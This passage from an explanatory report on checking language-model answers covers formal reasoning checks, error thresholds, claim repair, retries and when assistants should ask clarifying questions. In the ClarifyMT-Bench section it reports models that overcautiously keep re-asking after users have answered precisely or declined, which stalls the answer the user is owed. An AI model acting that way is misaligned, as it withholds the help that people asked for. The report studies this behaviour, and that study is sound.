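| One model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 49 | 622 (55.0%) | 92.7% |
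| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 (86.3%) | 89.2% |

The single judge with extended thinking approved almost four times as many correct answers as the formal check, and its approvals were nearly as reliable. Much of the formal check's high soundness therefore comes from approving so few answers. An and colleagues defend this trade-off for regulated industries, where wrongly telling a customer that they qualify for something can do real harm and a person can handle the unapproved answers. In this test, though, 89% of answers would have needed a person or a rewrite, because the system either judged them wrong or left them undecided.

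### How much rewriting and review help

Rewriting answers gets more of them approved. On human-reviewed policies from six businesses, the system approved 9% of answers at first and 46% after a model spent three rounds rewriting the rest using the solver's feedback. Within five rounds, rewriting succeeded for 83% of INVALID answers and 69% of SATISFIABLE ones, but for only 25% of those marked TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS and none marked IMPOSSIBLE. These rates differ because a model can add a missing condition to its answer but can't repair the policy's variables.

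These figures count an answer as fixed once the system approves it. In a separate test on the original benchmark, An and colleagues gave the final answers to a panel of three model judges. The results imply that the panel rejected about four in ten of the answers the formal check had approved. Many of these rejections may be mistaken, because the same type of panel rejected two-thirds of the right answers in the main test.

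Reviewing the rules helps too. For Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human review raised the share of correct answers that were approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to zero. The test had only 18 wrong answers, so zero wrong approvals is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Also, only about a third of the test cases were held out from the review.

There is little independent evidence on how well the checks work. tecRacer, a consultancy that works with AWS products, tried them on an imaginary company that insures people against mythical creatures. In its post *The cure?* (2025), the checks returned VALID in one run and TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS in another for the answer that a basic policy doesn't cover 51 zombies. The post says the data was the same, although the printed questions differ by one word ("hold" and "held"). The test is too small to give an error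 rate, but it suggests that operators should run important test cases more than once.

### Errors in the rules

A solver can prove a wrong answer valid if the rules are wrong. Ryanair's policy first says that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated can't get a refund, and later lists exceptions. The automatic translation into formal rules didn't connect the exceptions to the first rule. When an answer correctly said that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, the check returned IMPOSSIBLE and showed the two conflicting rules. This error was easy to spot because it caused a contradiction, but omitting a rule might not cause one.

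Sometimes the policy is ambiguous. Ryanair's policy says that passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but not whether this includes those who still took the flight, and only the company can settle that. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared nine language-model translations of ten provisions of EU law. A solver found cases in which the translations reached different outcomes, even when most of their structure matched. Reviewers who only compare the structure of the rules can miss important differences, so they also need to test the rules on specific cases.

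Large policies make review harder. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables in An and colleagues' test. Rules also change, so someone has to keep the logical version up to date.

### Errors in translation

The solver's proof applies to the translated text, and the translation into logic may be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, concludes that language models usually get the syntax of logic right but often get the meaning wrong. None of the studies reported a rate of meaning errors below 10% for open-ended tasks. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), another survey, says that checking the meaning is an open challenge.

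Other researchers are trying different checks on the translation:

- Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, and then test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. A mistake that survives the round trip would still pass.
- *FOL-Proof* (2026) derives the possible readings of a sentence by linguistic analysis, without relying on a language model for the verdict, and certifies a translation that matches at least one of them. For an ambiguous sentence, it could certify a reading the user didn't intend.
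- Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, avoid translating whole answers. Their system reviews contracts by having a model answer small factual questions about the text, and then applies a company's rules to those answers. People can inspect each answer separately, but a wrong one still leads to a wrong result.

### Subjects that don't fit into rules

Many questions don't have rules that a company could write down. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) says that automated reasoning needs precise definitions and isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment. A leave policy can require 12 months' service, for example, but if it also allows leave for "exceptional circumstances", a person has to decide what counts and give the solver that decision as a premise.

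The AWS product also supports only US English and can't check an answer while the model is still writing it. An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds, whereas HaluGate's grounding check typically takes 76 milliseconds. The longer delay may be acceptable for a decision about a mortgage or a refund, but it is long for an ordinary chat.

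## Setting the threshold and acting on a flagged answer

To use a risk score, an operator has to set a threshold and decide what happens to answers that score above it. A lower threshold catches more wrong answers but also flags more right ones.

### What a threshold does to 10,000 answers

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and 5% are wrong. At the chosen threshold, the check catches 80% of the errors and has a false alarm rate of 10%.

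| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Delivered | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |

If the system blocks every flagged answer, the error rate among delivered answers falls from 5% to about 1.2%, and coverage falls to 86.5%. About 70% of the blocked answers were right. In general, if a share e of answers is wrong, and the check catches a share s of the errors with a false alarm rate of f, then

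delivered error = e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguishes this rate from the number of errors per question asked, which is 1% here. A system can lower its errors per question asked just by answering fewer questions, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods only at the same coverage.

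At a fixed coverage, the error rate depends heavily on the choice of risk score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had Qwen-7B deliver 80% of its answers to multiple-choice science questions. The error rate was 36.9% when answers were selected by average token probability and 27.1% when they were selected by the model's verification of its own answers. On TruthfulQA, self-verification lowered the rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another score based on token probabilities did better, at 37.5%.

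Whether to give up coverage depends on how costly a wrong answer is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the formula

utility = coverage × (1 − delivered error − τ),

where τ is the accuracy an answer needs to be worth giving, and declining every question scores zero. If τ is 0.9, delivering all 10,000 answers scores 0.05 and blocking the flagged ones scores about 0.08.

### How an average hides the hard questions

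Now suppose the same assistant receives 1,000 hard questions and answers 30% of them wrongly. The check catches only 55% of these errors and has a false alarm rate of 35%, so it flags 165 wrong answers and 245 right ones. Of the 590 answers the assistant delivers, 135 are wrong, or about 23%. The utility is about −0.08, so the operator would do better to decline all 1,000 questions. To reduce the error rate among delivered answers to 5% with the same false alarm rate, the check would have to catch 92% of the errors.

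Overall figures can hide this. If 200 of the original 10,000 questions were this hard, the system would deliver 118 answers to them, 27 of them wrong. The delivered error on the other 9,800 questions would be 0.9%, and the overall delivered error would still be 1.2%. The hard questions would make up 2% of the traffic but 27% of the wrong answers that reach users.

### Choosing the threshold from labelled examples

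Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps the error rate within a chosen limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for whole answers.

1. The model answers a set of questions like those it will face in use, and someone labels each answer right or wrong.
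2. For each possible threshold, the operator counts how many answers the system would deliver and how many of those are wrong.
3. From these counts, the operator calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.
4. The operator picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit.

Suppose the error rate must be at most 10%, with 95% confidence. At one threshold, the system delivers 300 answers, 20 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 6.7% and the upper bound is just under 10%, so this threshold passes. At a more permissive threshold, the system delivers 350 answers, 30 of them wrong. The observed rate is 8.6%, but the upper bound is above 11%, so this threshold fails.

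The guarantee is P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ, where R is the true error rate among delivered answers, α is the limit (0.10) and δ is the accepted chance that R exceeds α (0.05). A stricter limit requires more labels. Even if every delivered example is right, the operator needs 29 labeled examples to support a 10% limit and 299 to support a 1% limit.

Salem and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions. The threshold lowered Qwen3-4B's error rate from 12.6% to an average of 7.0%, at 84.9% coverage. However, the observed error exceeded 10% in 11% of the 500 trials. The researchers attribute this to having few labelled examples, but chance variation in the test sets and the search over 100 thresholds may also have contributed.

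*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another version, which works on individual claims. For each labelled answer, the operator finds the lowest support score above which every claim is true. With 99 labelled answers and a 10% limit, the operator takes the 90th lowest of these scores as the threshold. The system then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the threshold. The probability that all the remaining claims are true is at least 90%.

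An answer with no claims left also counts as fully true. Chen and colleagues found that strict limits left many answers empty or with too little content to be useful. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead steers the model towards answers whose claims score well, and reports that these answers are more useful than answers with claims deleted.

### When the guarantee fails

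The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the live questions are like random draws from the same pool. Salem and colleagues set a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials. The researchers defined difficulty by the model's own risk score, which could exaggerate the problem, but when they used another model's score, Qwen3-4B still exceeded the limit in 31% of trials.

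The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. After the operator changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%. A new threshold based on fresh labels reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) likewise finds that changing only the settings used to run a model can invalidate the guarantee. Operators therefore need to recheck the threshold after any update to the model, its prompt or its settings.

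The bound also applies only to the average, so hard questions can have a much higher error rate even when it holds, as in the example above. Salem and colleagues address this by setting separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions. This lowered Qwen3-4B's average error from 7.0% to 1.8%, and the overall rate never exceeded the limit in 500 trials. But coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8%. For Gemma-3-4B, whose risk scores were poor, coverage fell from 29.4% to 8.4%. These are small models on multiple-choice questions, so the exact losses in coverage may not carry over to a chat assistant.

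Separate thresholds also require the system to recognise which group a question belongs to. This is difficult for ambiguous questions, since ambiguity predictors have an AUROC of only about 0.7. And if the labels count an answer to any defensible reading as correct, the guarantee doesn't cover the risk that the user meant a different reading.

### Deleting or rewriting a claim

Blocking a long answer because of one bad claim wastes the rest of it. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three kinds of repair on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. One example contains the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supports only the possible prison term. Rewriting the claim as "She could face 15 years in prison" keeps the supported part, which deleting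 the whole claim would lose.

| Repair | Text kept | Answers still judged to contain a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% |
| Delete the claim | 64.3% | 54.4% |
| Replace it with source text, or delete it | Not stated overall | 61.9% |
| Rewrite it; if that fails, replace or delete it | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The ranking of the repairs is more reliable than the percentages. Two other model judges produced the same ranking, but the judge that produced these figures found hallucinations in 74.4% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean.

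The claim checker caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but the annotators had marked no error in 60% of the claims it flagged. As a result, the system also edited 83.5% of the answers in which they had found no error. The study can't establish whether these edits damaged sound answers or removed errors the annotators had missed. Repair can also go wrong when a claim really is unsupported. In one case, the system replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its menu.

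In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then checked each claim against the guidelines and had refuted claims rewritten. People reviewed the flagged claims and found that 45% to 51% were real errors, depending on how the system searched the guidelines. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the real errors, while three runs combined caught 71% to 80%.

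The process reduced genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%, but the corrections had introduced 35% of the remaining errors. The 1.7% may be too low. When an expert reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, the estimated share of wrong claims was 3.2%.

### Asking the model to try again

A system can also discard a flagged answer and generate a new one. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) tested this on difficult arithmetic problems with GPT-3.5, an old model. With a perfect checker, regeneration corrected 46.6% of the wrong answers. With a real checker, it corrected 38.6% but also made 4.5% of the right answers wrong.

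At those rates, regeneration would raise accuracy only if more than about 10% of the original answers were wrong. In the first example, where 5% were wrong, it would fix 193 of the 500 wrong answers but make about 426 of the 9,500 right ones wrong. A stronger model would have different rates, so an operator should measure how often retries fix and break answers before turning them on automatically.

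A system can limit the damage from false alarms by keeping the original answer unless a replacement passes a further check. If no replacement passes, a false alarm does no harm. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) uses this design for models that turn planning problems into equations. Its screening step flagged 94.1% of 442 wrong outputs.

Feedback that specifies the fault also helps. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, agents recovered from 37.0% of blocked tool calls when the message identified the doubtful value, compared with 23.9% when it stated only that the call was blocked.

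### Choosing among several answers

Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, combine retries with a choice between answers. Their system answers questions about data tables.

1. Several agents each write and run a program to answer the question.
2. If there are three or more results, a model judge compares them in pairs until two remain.
3. A guardrail examines the programs and their results, and either picks one or rejects them all.
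4. After a rejection, the agents receive criticism and try again, up to a set number of times.
5. If every attempt fails, the user receives an explanation instead of an answer.

On 246 questions, accuracy rose from 39% with one agent and no retries to 71% with two agents and up to four retries. The full system corrected 79 of the 150 wrong answers and made one of the 96 right answers wrong. A smaller model corrected 74 of 153 wrong answers but made 11 of 93 right answers wrong. One agent with up to four retries reached 67% with about 1.1 times as many tokens as the baseline.

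The guardrail contributes less than these gains suggest. In a separate run with four agents, it made 263 decisions. It chose a right answer in 86.3% of the cases where at least one candidate was right, but rejected all the candidates in only 6 of the 59 cases (10.2%) where none was. Overall, it delivered a right answer in 66.9% of decisions, compared with 63.1% for majority voting and 62.9% for picking a candidate at random. Since a random candidate was right so often, the 39% baseline looks unusually low, and much of the improvement must come from something other than selection.

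Picariello and colleagues think most of the remaining errors are misreadings of the question. If so, the weak rejection rate matters most for ambiguous questions, where every agent may choose the same wrong reading.

### Suggesting another question or passing it to a person

A refusal is more useful if it suggests what the user could ask instead. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant for academic policy at the University of South Carolina. When the assistant refuses a question as out of scope, it picks out the keywords and searches for related policies. If it finds any, it offers rephrased questions that the student can click. This adds about 150 milliseconds, but the paper does not yet measure whether students benefit.

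In a small test, the assistant refused 12 of 14 questions it should not answer, such as requests for course recommendations, and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones. One of the two questions it failed to refuse was about the Aiken campus. It answered with rules for the Columbia campus, and the guardrail didn't detect the error.

If the search finds no close match, the assistant refers the student to a human adviser. Torkian and Zhou do not report how often this happens or how well it works. The main drawback of such referrals is the staff time they take. In the first example, reviewing 1,350 flagged answers at three minutes each would take 67.5 hours, including 47.5 hours on answers that were right.

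A second check can reduce this work. *PGuard* (2026), a filter for harmful content, runs a fast check on everything and sends only flagged text to a slower reasoning model. If a similar second check examined the 1,350 flagged answers and flagged 90% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, people would review 550 answers instead of 1,350. The system would release 40 more wrong answers and 760 more right ones, raising the delivered error from about 1.2% to 1.5%.

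### Checking text that is already on screen

Many assistants show each word as the model writes it, so a check on the finished answer comes too late to block anything. The system must either hold the text back or check it in pieces. *SentGuard* (2026), another harmful-content filter, gives formulas for the delay, and these apply to any check, including checks for accuracy.

The table uses SentGuard's average answer of 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces, and assumes the model writes 50 tokens a second. It compares SentGuard's 36-millisecond check with a two-second check by a model judge.

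| When the check runs | First text appears (36 ms / 2 s check) | Answer complete (36 ms / 2 s check) |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after the whole answer | 3.2 s / 5.2 s | 3.2 s / 5.2 s |
| After each piece, while the model waits | 0.2 s / 2.2 s | 3.8 s / 35.2 s |
| After each piece, while the model continues | 0.2 s / 2.2 s | 3.2 s / 32.2 s |

If the check is fast, running it on pieces of the answer lets the user see the first text much sooner, with almost no drawback. A slow check is better run once, on the whole answer. If the system doesn't hold text back until the check finishes, a slow check also lets some bad text through. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) calculates that if a check takes one to two times as long as the model takes to write a token, about one extra token reaches the user.

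Partial text is also harder to judge. *FreoStream* (2026) notes that a check on unfinished text lacks the words still to come. This is a particular problem for accuracy, because "You can get a refund" may be wrong by itself but right once the model adds "if you cancel within 24 hours". A check on the first piece might flag a correct answer, and no check on single pieces can detect that the model never added a necessary condition.

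### What the impossibility proof covers

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a limit on all output guardrails. The paper calls a guardrail exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite text, an exact guardrail exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the rules forbid it.

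If an algorithm can decide whether a text is forbidden, it can serve as the guardrail. Conversely, someone with an exact guardrail can use it to decide whether a text is forbidden, by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce the text and running the guardrail on the result.

For some rules, no algorithm can correctly classify every text as forbidden or permitted. For example, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such an algorithm for a rule that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and permits every true one. Under a rule like this, every guardrail misjudges infinitely many texts, however strong the model it uses as a judge, and any guardrail that blocks all the forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

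The proof leaves several possibilities open:

- **Low error rates.** The misjudged texts may almost never occur. For any pattern of use, there is a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes, although no general method can construct it.
- **Limited length.** If a product caps the length of its answers, the number of possible outputs is finite and an exact guardrail exists in principle. It may still be impractical to build.
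- **Simpler rules.** An exact guardrail can enforce a list of banned phrases, for example.
- **Actions.** A monitor that sees every action an agent takes, and can stop each one, can exactly enforce a list of forbidden actions.

The proof also treats the rules as a fixed set of forbidden texts. But whether "the trial lasts 14 days" is wrong depends on which plan the customer meant, so even a guardrail that enforced these rules exactly could let through a wrong answer to an ambiguous question.

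## Recognising an ambiguous question and deciding whether to ask

An output guardrail can't determine which reading the user meant, so the model or the software around it has to handle the ambiguity before the model answers.

### Four ways to respond

When someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, an assistant has four options.

| Option | Reply | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the likeliest reading | "16 November 2001." | If the user meant the premiere, nothing warns them |
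| State an assumption and answer | "Assuming you mean the cinema release, 16 November 2001." | The user has to notice a wrong assumption and correct it |
| Answer each reading | "It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November." | The reply gets longer with every reading |
| Ask | "Do you mean the premiere or the cinema release?" | The user has to wait and reply |

### When asking is worth the trouble

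Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one scores −1, and asking costs c in the user's time and patience. If the likeliest reading has probability p, answering it scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Asking scores 1 − c, assuming that the reply settles the matter and the model then answers correctly. So asking is better than answering the likeliest reading when

p < 1 − c/2.

With c = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.9. The assistant should ask if p is 0.6 and answer if p is 0.95.

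The other two options fit the same scheme. The table uses assumed penalties of 0.1 when the user has to read a second date and 0.4 when the user has to read and correct a wrong answer.

| Option | Average score, p = 0.6 | Average score, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the likeliest reading | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| State an assumption; users always notice if it is wrong | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| State an assumption; users notice half the time | 0.52 | 0.94 |
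| Answer both readings | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ask | 0.80 | 0.80 |

On these figures, if p is 0.6, the best choice for the film question is to answer both readings. At that value of p, users would have to notice a wrong assumption at least 94% of the time for stating an assumption to be better than asking a clarifying question.

The cut-off is higher when a wrong answer would do more harm. If a wrong answer scores −L instead of −1, the cut-off becomes 1 − c/(1 + L). With c = 0.2 and L = 9, which might suit a question about a drug dose, the cut-off is 0.98, so the assistant should ask even if its probability of being right is 0.95.

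Whether to ask also depends on how much the reply would help. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a version of the rule for users whose replies are sometimes wrong. Under this version, the model should ask only if its chance of error without asking exceeds the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the replies. If 5% of replies are misleading, the cut-off in the film example falls from 0.90 to 0.85. A weak model should also ask less often. If it answers only 70% of questions correctly once the reading is clear, the cut-off is about 0.86.

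*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that asking a clarifying question has no value if no possible reply would change what the system does next. For example, a user who wants only the year of the film's release gets "2001" on either reading, so the system doesn't need to ask which one they meant.

Requests with many missing details need a slightly different calculation. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) scores a response as n − k − B, where n is the number of the user's preferences, k is the number of questions asked and B is the number of preferences the model guesses wrongly. Each preference has two possible values, so a sensible guess loses at most half a point on average, whereas a question always loses one point. Asking therefore improves the expected score only if the reply also helps the model guess other preferences. The paper also tries other ratios between the penalties for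 questions and wrong guesses.

### Estimating the value of a question

A real assistant doesn't know p. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate it as follows.

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It calculates the expected score of the best action available now, V(now).
3. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible replies, and re-estimates the probabilities after each one.
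4. It averages the scores of the best actions after those replies, then subtracts V(now) and the cost of asking.
5. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero, and otherwise acts.

The net value of asking a question is Σ p(y) V(after y) − V(now) − c, where y ranges over the possible replies. For the film at p = 0.6, this is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the assistant should ask.

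Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had picked the best settings for the alternatives. It also asked more questions when the stakes were higher. When the task was to diagnose a disease, which was worth ten times as much as guessing an animal, it kept asking for several rounds longer than a confidence threshold did, with the same penalty per question.

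The method did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In the guessing games with Gemini, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for the best alternative. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. It evidently overestimated how much its questions would help, perhaps because the model's probabilities were poor. The researchers found these probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals.

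*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 2,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, with a language model playing the user. On GPT-5.4-mini, methods that asked to reduce uncertainty, without considering whether the answer would improve, reached about the same accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as this method.

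They also ran a version that let the simulated user correct a wrong answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, their method then needed fewer questions and corrections in total, because it often answered first and waited to be corrected, while every other method needed more. This supports stating an assumption when users can easily correct it, but the simulated user reliably spoke up when an answer missed the point, and real users may not.

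### Recognising ambiguity but not asking

Most models don't run such a calculation, and by default they rarely ask clarifying questions. Su and Cardie gave ten models the same 1,000 questions, once to answer and once to judge whether each was ambiguous. Eight of the models recognised between 60% and 80% of the 575 ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. When asked to answer those questions, seven models gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and no model asked a clarifying question more than 4.9% of the time.

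The table shows six of the models, without retrieved documents.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
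| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Su and Cardie describe the gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking about it as "knowing but not showing", and suggest that training has rewarded models for direct answers. The gap is real, but the phrase overstates how well the models recognise ambiguity, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When each model's accuracy on ambiguous and clear questions is averaged, the ten models score between 51% and 62%, while guessing would score 50%. The two models that asked for clarification most often, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B, did so slightly more for clear questions than for ambiguous ones.

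Models asked clarifying questions even less often when given retrieved documents. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie think that relevant passages lead models to treat the question as answerable. In principle, documents should instead help a model detect a second interpretation, since AmbigQA's annotators often found one only after reading several pages.

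The judgments fit this explanation. With documents, GPT-4o correctly identified more of the clear questions as clear (64%, up from 38% without them) but fewer of the ambiguous ones as ambiguous (62%, down from 80%). It had become more likely to call any question clear. A company that adds retrieval to its assistant may therefore get better answers but fewer warnings about ambiguity.

### Newer models

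Models newer than Su and Cardie's behave similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a prompt that let it reason and then either ask or answer. It rarely asked, and it asked even less often at any reasoning effort above "low". Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The models seem to use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether the question is clear.

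In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected conversations in which people asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about their own health. The model's first reply contained a specific clarifying question in 8% of cases and no question in 90%. Many of these people asked what was causing their symptoms, which a doctor would rarely answer without asking questions first.

These studies tested only fast, fairly cheap models. The largest models of late 2026 may ask more often, especially if their developers have trained them to.

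### Conversations of several turns

An assistant also has to decide when to stop asking, which early tests didn't cover. For *CLAMBER*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) built about 12,000 items to test whether models could identify ambiguous requests and write good clarifying questions. The models did poorly at both. Showing them examples or having them reason step by step helped them only marginally in spotting ambiguity, and could make them overconfident.

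In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the test to conversations. They started with 1,020 ambiguous requests, each paired with a clarifying question, and wrote six continuations of each, making 6,120 dialogues. In two of the continuations, the user answers precisely or declines to answer, and the model should then answer the request. In the other four, the user is vague, goes off topic, contradicts themselves or gets a fact wrong, and the model should ask again.

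The table shows how often some of the ten models made the right choice after the user's reply. The last row is a calculation for a system that always asks again.

| Model | User answers precisely | User declines | Four unhelpful replies | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4% | 39.0% | 88.4% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 35.6% | 94.1% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 14.5% | 92.8% | 72.4% |
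| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 40.7% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| o3 | 55.9% | 56.5% | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6% | 72.9% | 44.5% | 57.9% |
| Always ask again | 0% | 0% | 100% | 66.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly asked when they should have answered, although Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, which is true of Qwen2.5-7B. Claude asked again in 63% of the cases where the user had just given a precise answer, and Gemini did so in 85% of the cases where the user had declined to say more. Two of the six models in the table did worse than a system that always asks. The task may have encouraged questions, because it explicitly offered models the choice of asking or answering, whereas Su and Cardie's models were given only a question.

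The paper also reports that accuracy falls as conversations get longer, with GPT-4.1 dropping from 77.7% on the first turn to 56.9% on the second. However, the second-turn figures seem to be the share of conversations in which both decisions were right, which would be lower even if the model were equally good at every turn. For all ten models, the second-turn figure is within about a point of the first-turn accuracy multiplied by the average in the table above.

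### A remedy that tracks what is missing

Luo and colleagues' remedy, ClarifyAgent, splits the decision into several steps, each with its own model call. Suppose a user asks how to get to London, the assistant asks where they are starting from, and the user replies "somewhere up north".

1. One step extracts the details given so far and marks each as filled, unfilled or in conflict. The starting point is still unfilled.
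2. Another step classifies the user as one of the six types. This user is vague.
3. A tracker updates the list of details that the answer depends on.
4. A planner decides whether to ask or answer. Since a vague user may still supply the detail, it asks for the nearest town. If the user had declined, it would answer.
5. A final step writes the question or the answer, and states any remaining assumption.

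This raised average accuracy from 71.2% to 88.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 57.9% to 88.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's score for users who decline rose from 44.4% to 81.7%. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered Llama's average to 64.7%, mainly because the model kept questioning users who had already answered precisely.

The test favours ClarifyAgent, though, because the method sorts users into the same six types that the researchers used to write the dialogues, and the type alone determines the right choice. Real users don't fall neatly into six types, and one person may be precise about a date and vague about a budget. When the researchers removed the classification step, Qwen's average fell to 81.5%, still far above its starting point, so tracking the missing details probably helps even without classifying users.

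### Telling the model to ask

The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to ask when something is unclear. In Dong and colleagues' tests, this worked better than never asking, but it was inconsistent and did worse than the more structured methods. In Su and Cardie's appendix, GPT-4.1's accuracy on ambiguous questions was 52.0% with a setting labelled "refuse if ambiguous" and 53.2% without it, so the model probably refused very few of them.

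Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, tested a more detailed instruction. They recorded 171 questions from skin cancer patients practising wound dressing with a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated. Of the 160 that needed a reply, 42% depended on something that couldn't be settled from the written procedure, such as what a patient was holding when they asked, "Is this the tape?"

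The researchers then gave the questions to language models that couldn't see the patient. They instructed the models not to assume anything they couldn't observe, to offer a description, a criterion or a clarifying question instead, and not to move on until the current step was complete. Across six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, 47.5% of the answers still contained an error. The best combination of model and background material had an error rate of 28.1%.

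Some of these errors had causes other than failing to ask. In the main test, which didn't include the instruction, the largest category of errors for most models was mistakes about the care itself. The instruction improved performance, but its exact effect is hard to measure because only three models were given both tests. GPT-4o marked the responses, and its verdicts matched the human consensus about 84% of the time.

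Extra documents could also do harm, as Su and Cardie's passages did. When the models in the main test received the full 14-step procedure, they began telling the patient to start a later step too soon in 35 answers and stopped doing so in only seven. The procedure listed the later steps but didn't show whether the patient was ready for them.

An instruction works better if it doesn't require the model to use judgment. Sayres and colleagues told one version of their health assistant to ask four to ten questions before answering, and it did ask. Getting a model to ask only when it should is harder. An operator who knows which detail is usually missing, such as the customer's plan, can require the assistant to ask for it.

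### The case for fewer questions

If GPT-4.1 asked a question every time it judged a request ambiguous, most of its questions could be unnecessary. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests need clarifying. At the rates Su and Cardie measured, the model would ask about 76 of these and about 466 of the other 900, so 86% of its questions would be unnecessary. It might also ask again after the user had clarified, because it judged 52% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, although annotators had reworded them to have a single meaning. Some of AmbigQA's labels are wrong, but far too few to explain this rate.

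Human experts also seem to ask sparingly. Bali and colleagues had a medical professional and another researcher write reference replies to the 171 patient questions, using only the information the language models had. They asked for clarification in only four replies. In 36 they described what the patient should look for, and in five they gave a test the patient could apply. For the tape, a description such as "white and cloth-like, about an inch wide" lets patients check for themselves without another exchange. This is a useful variation on the four options when the user can see a detail that the model is missing.

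### How users react

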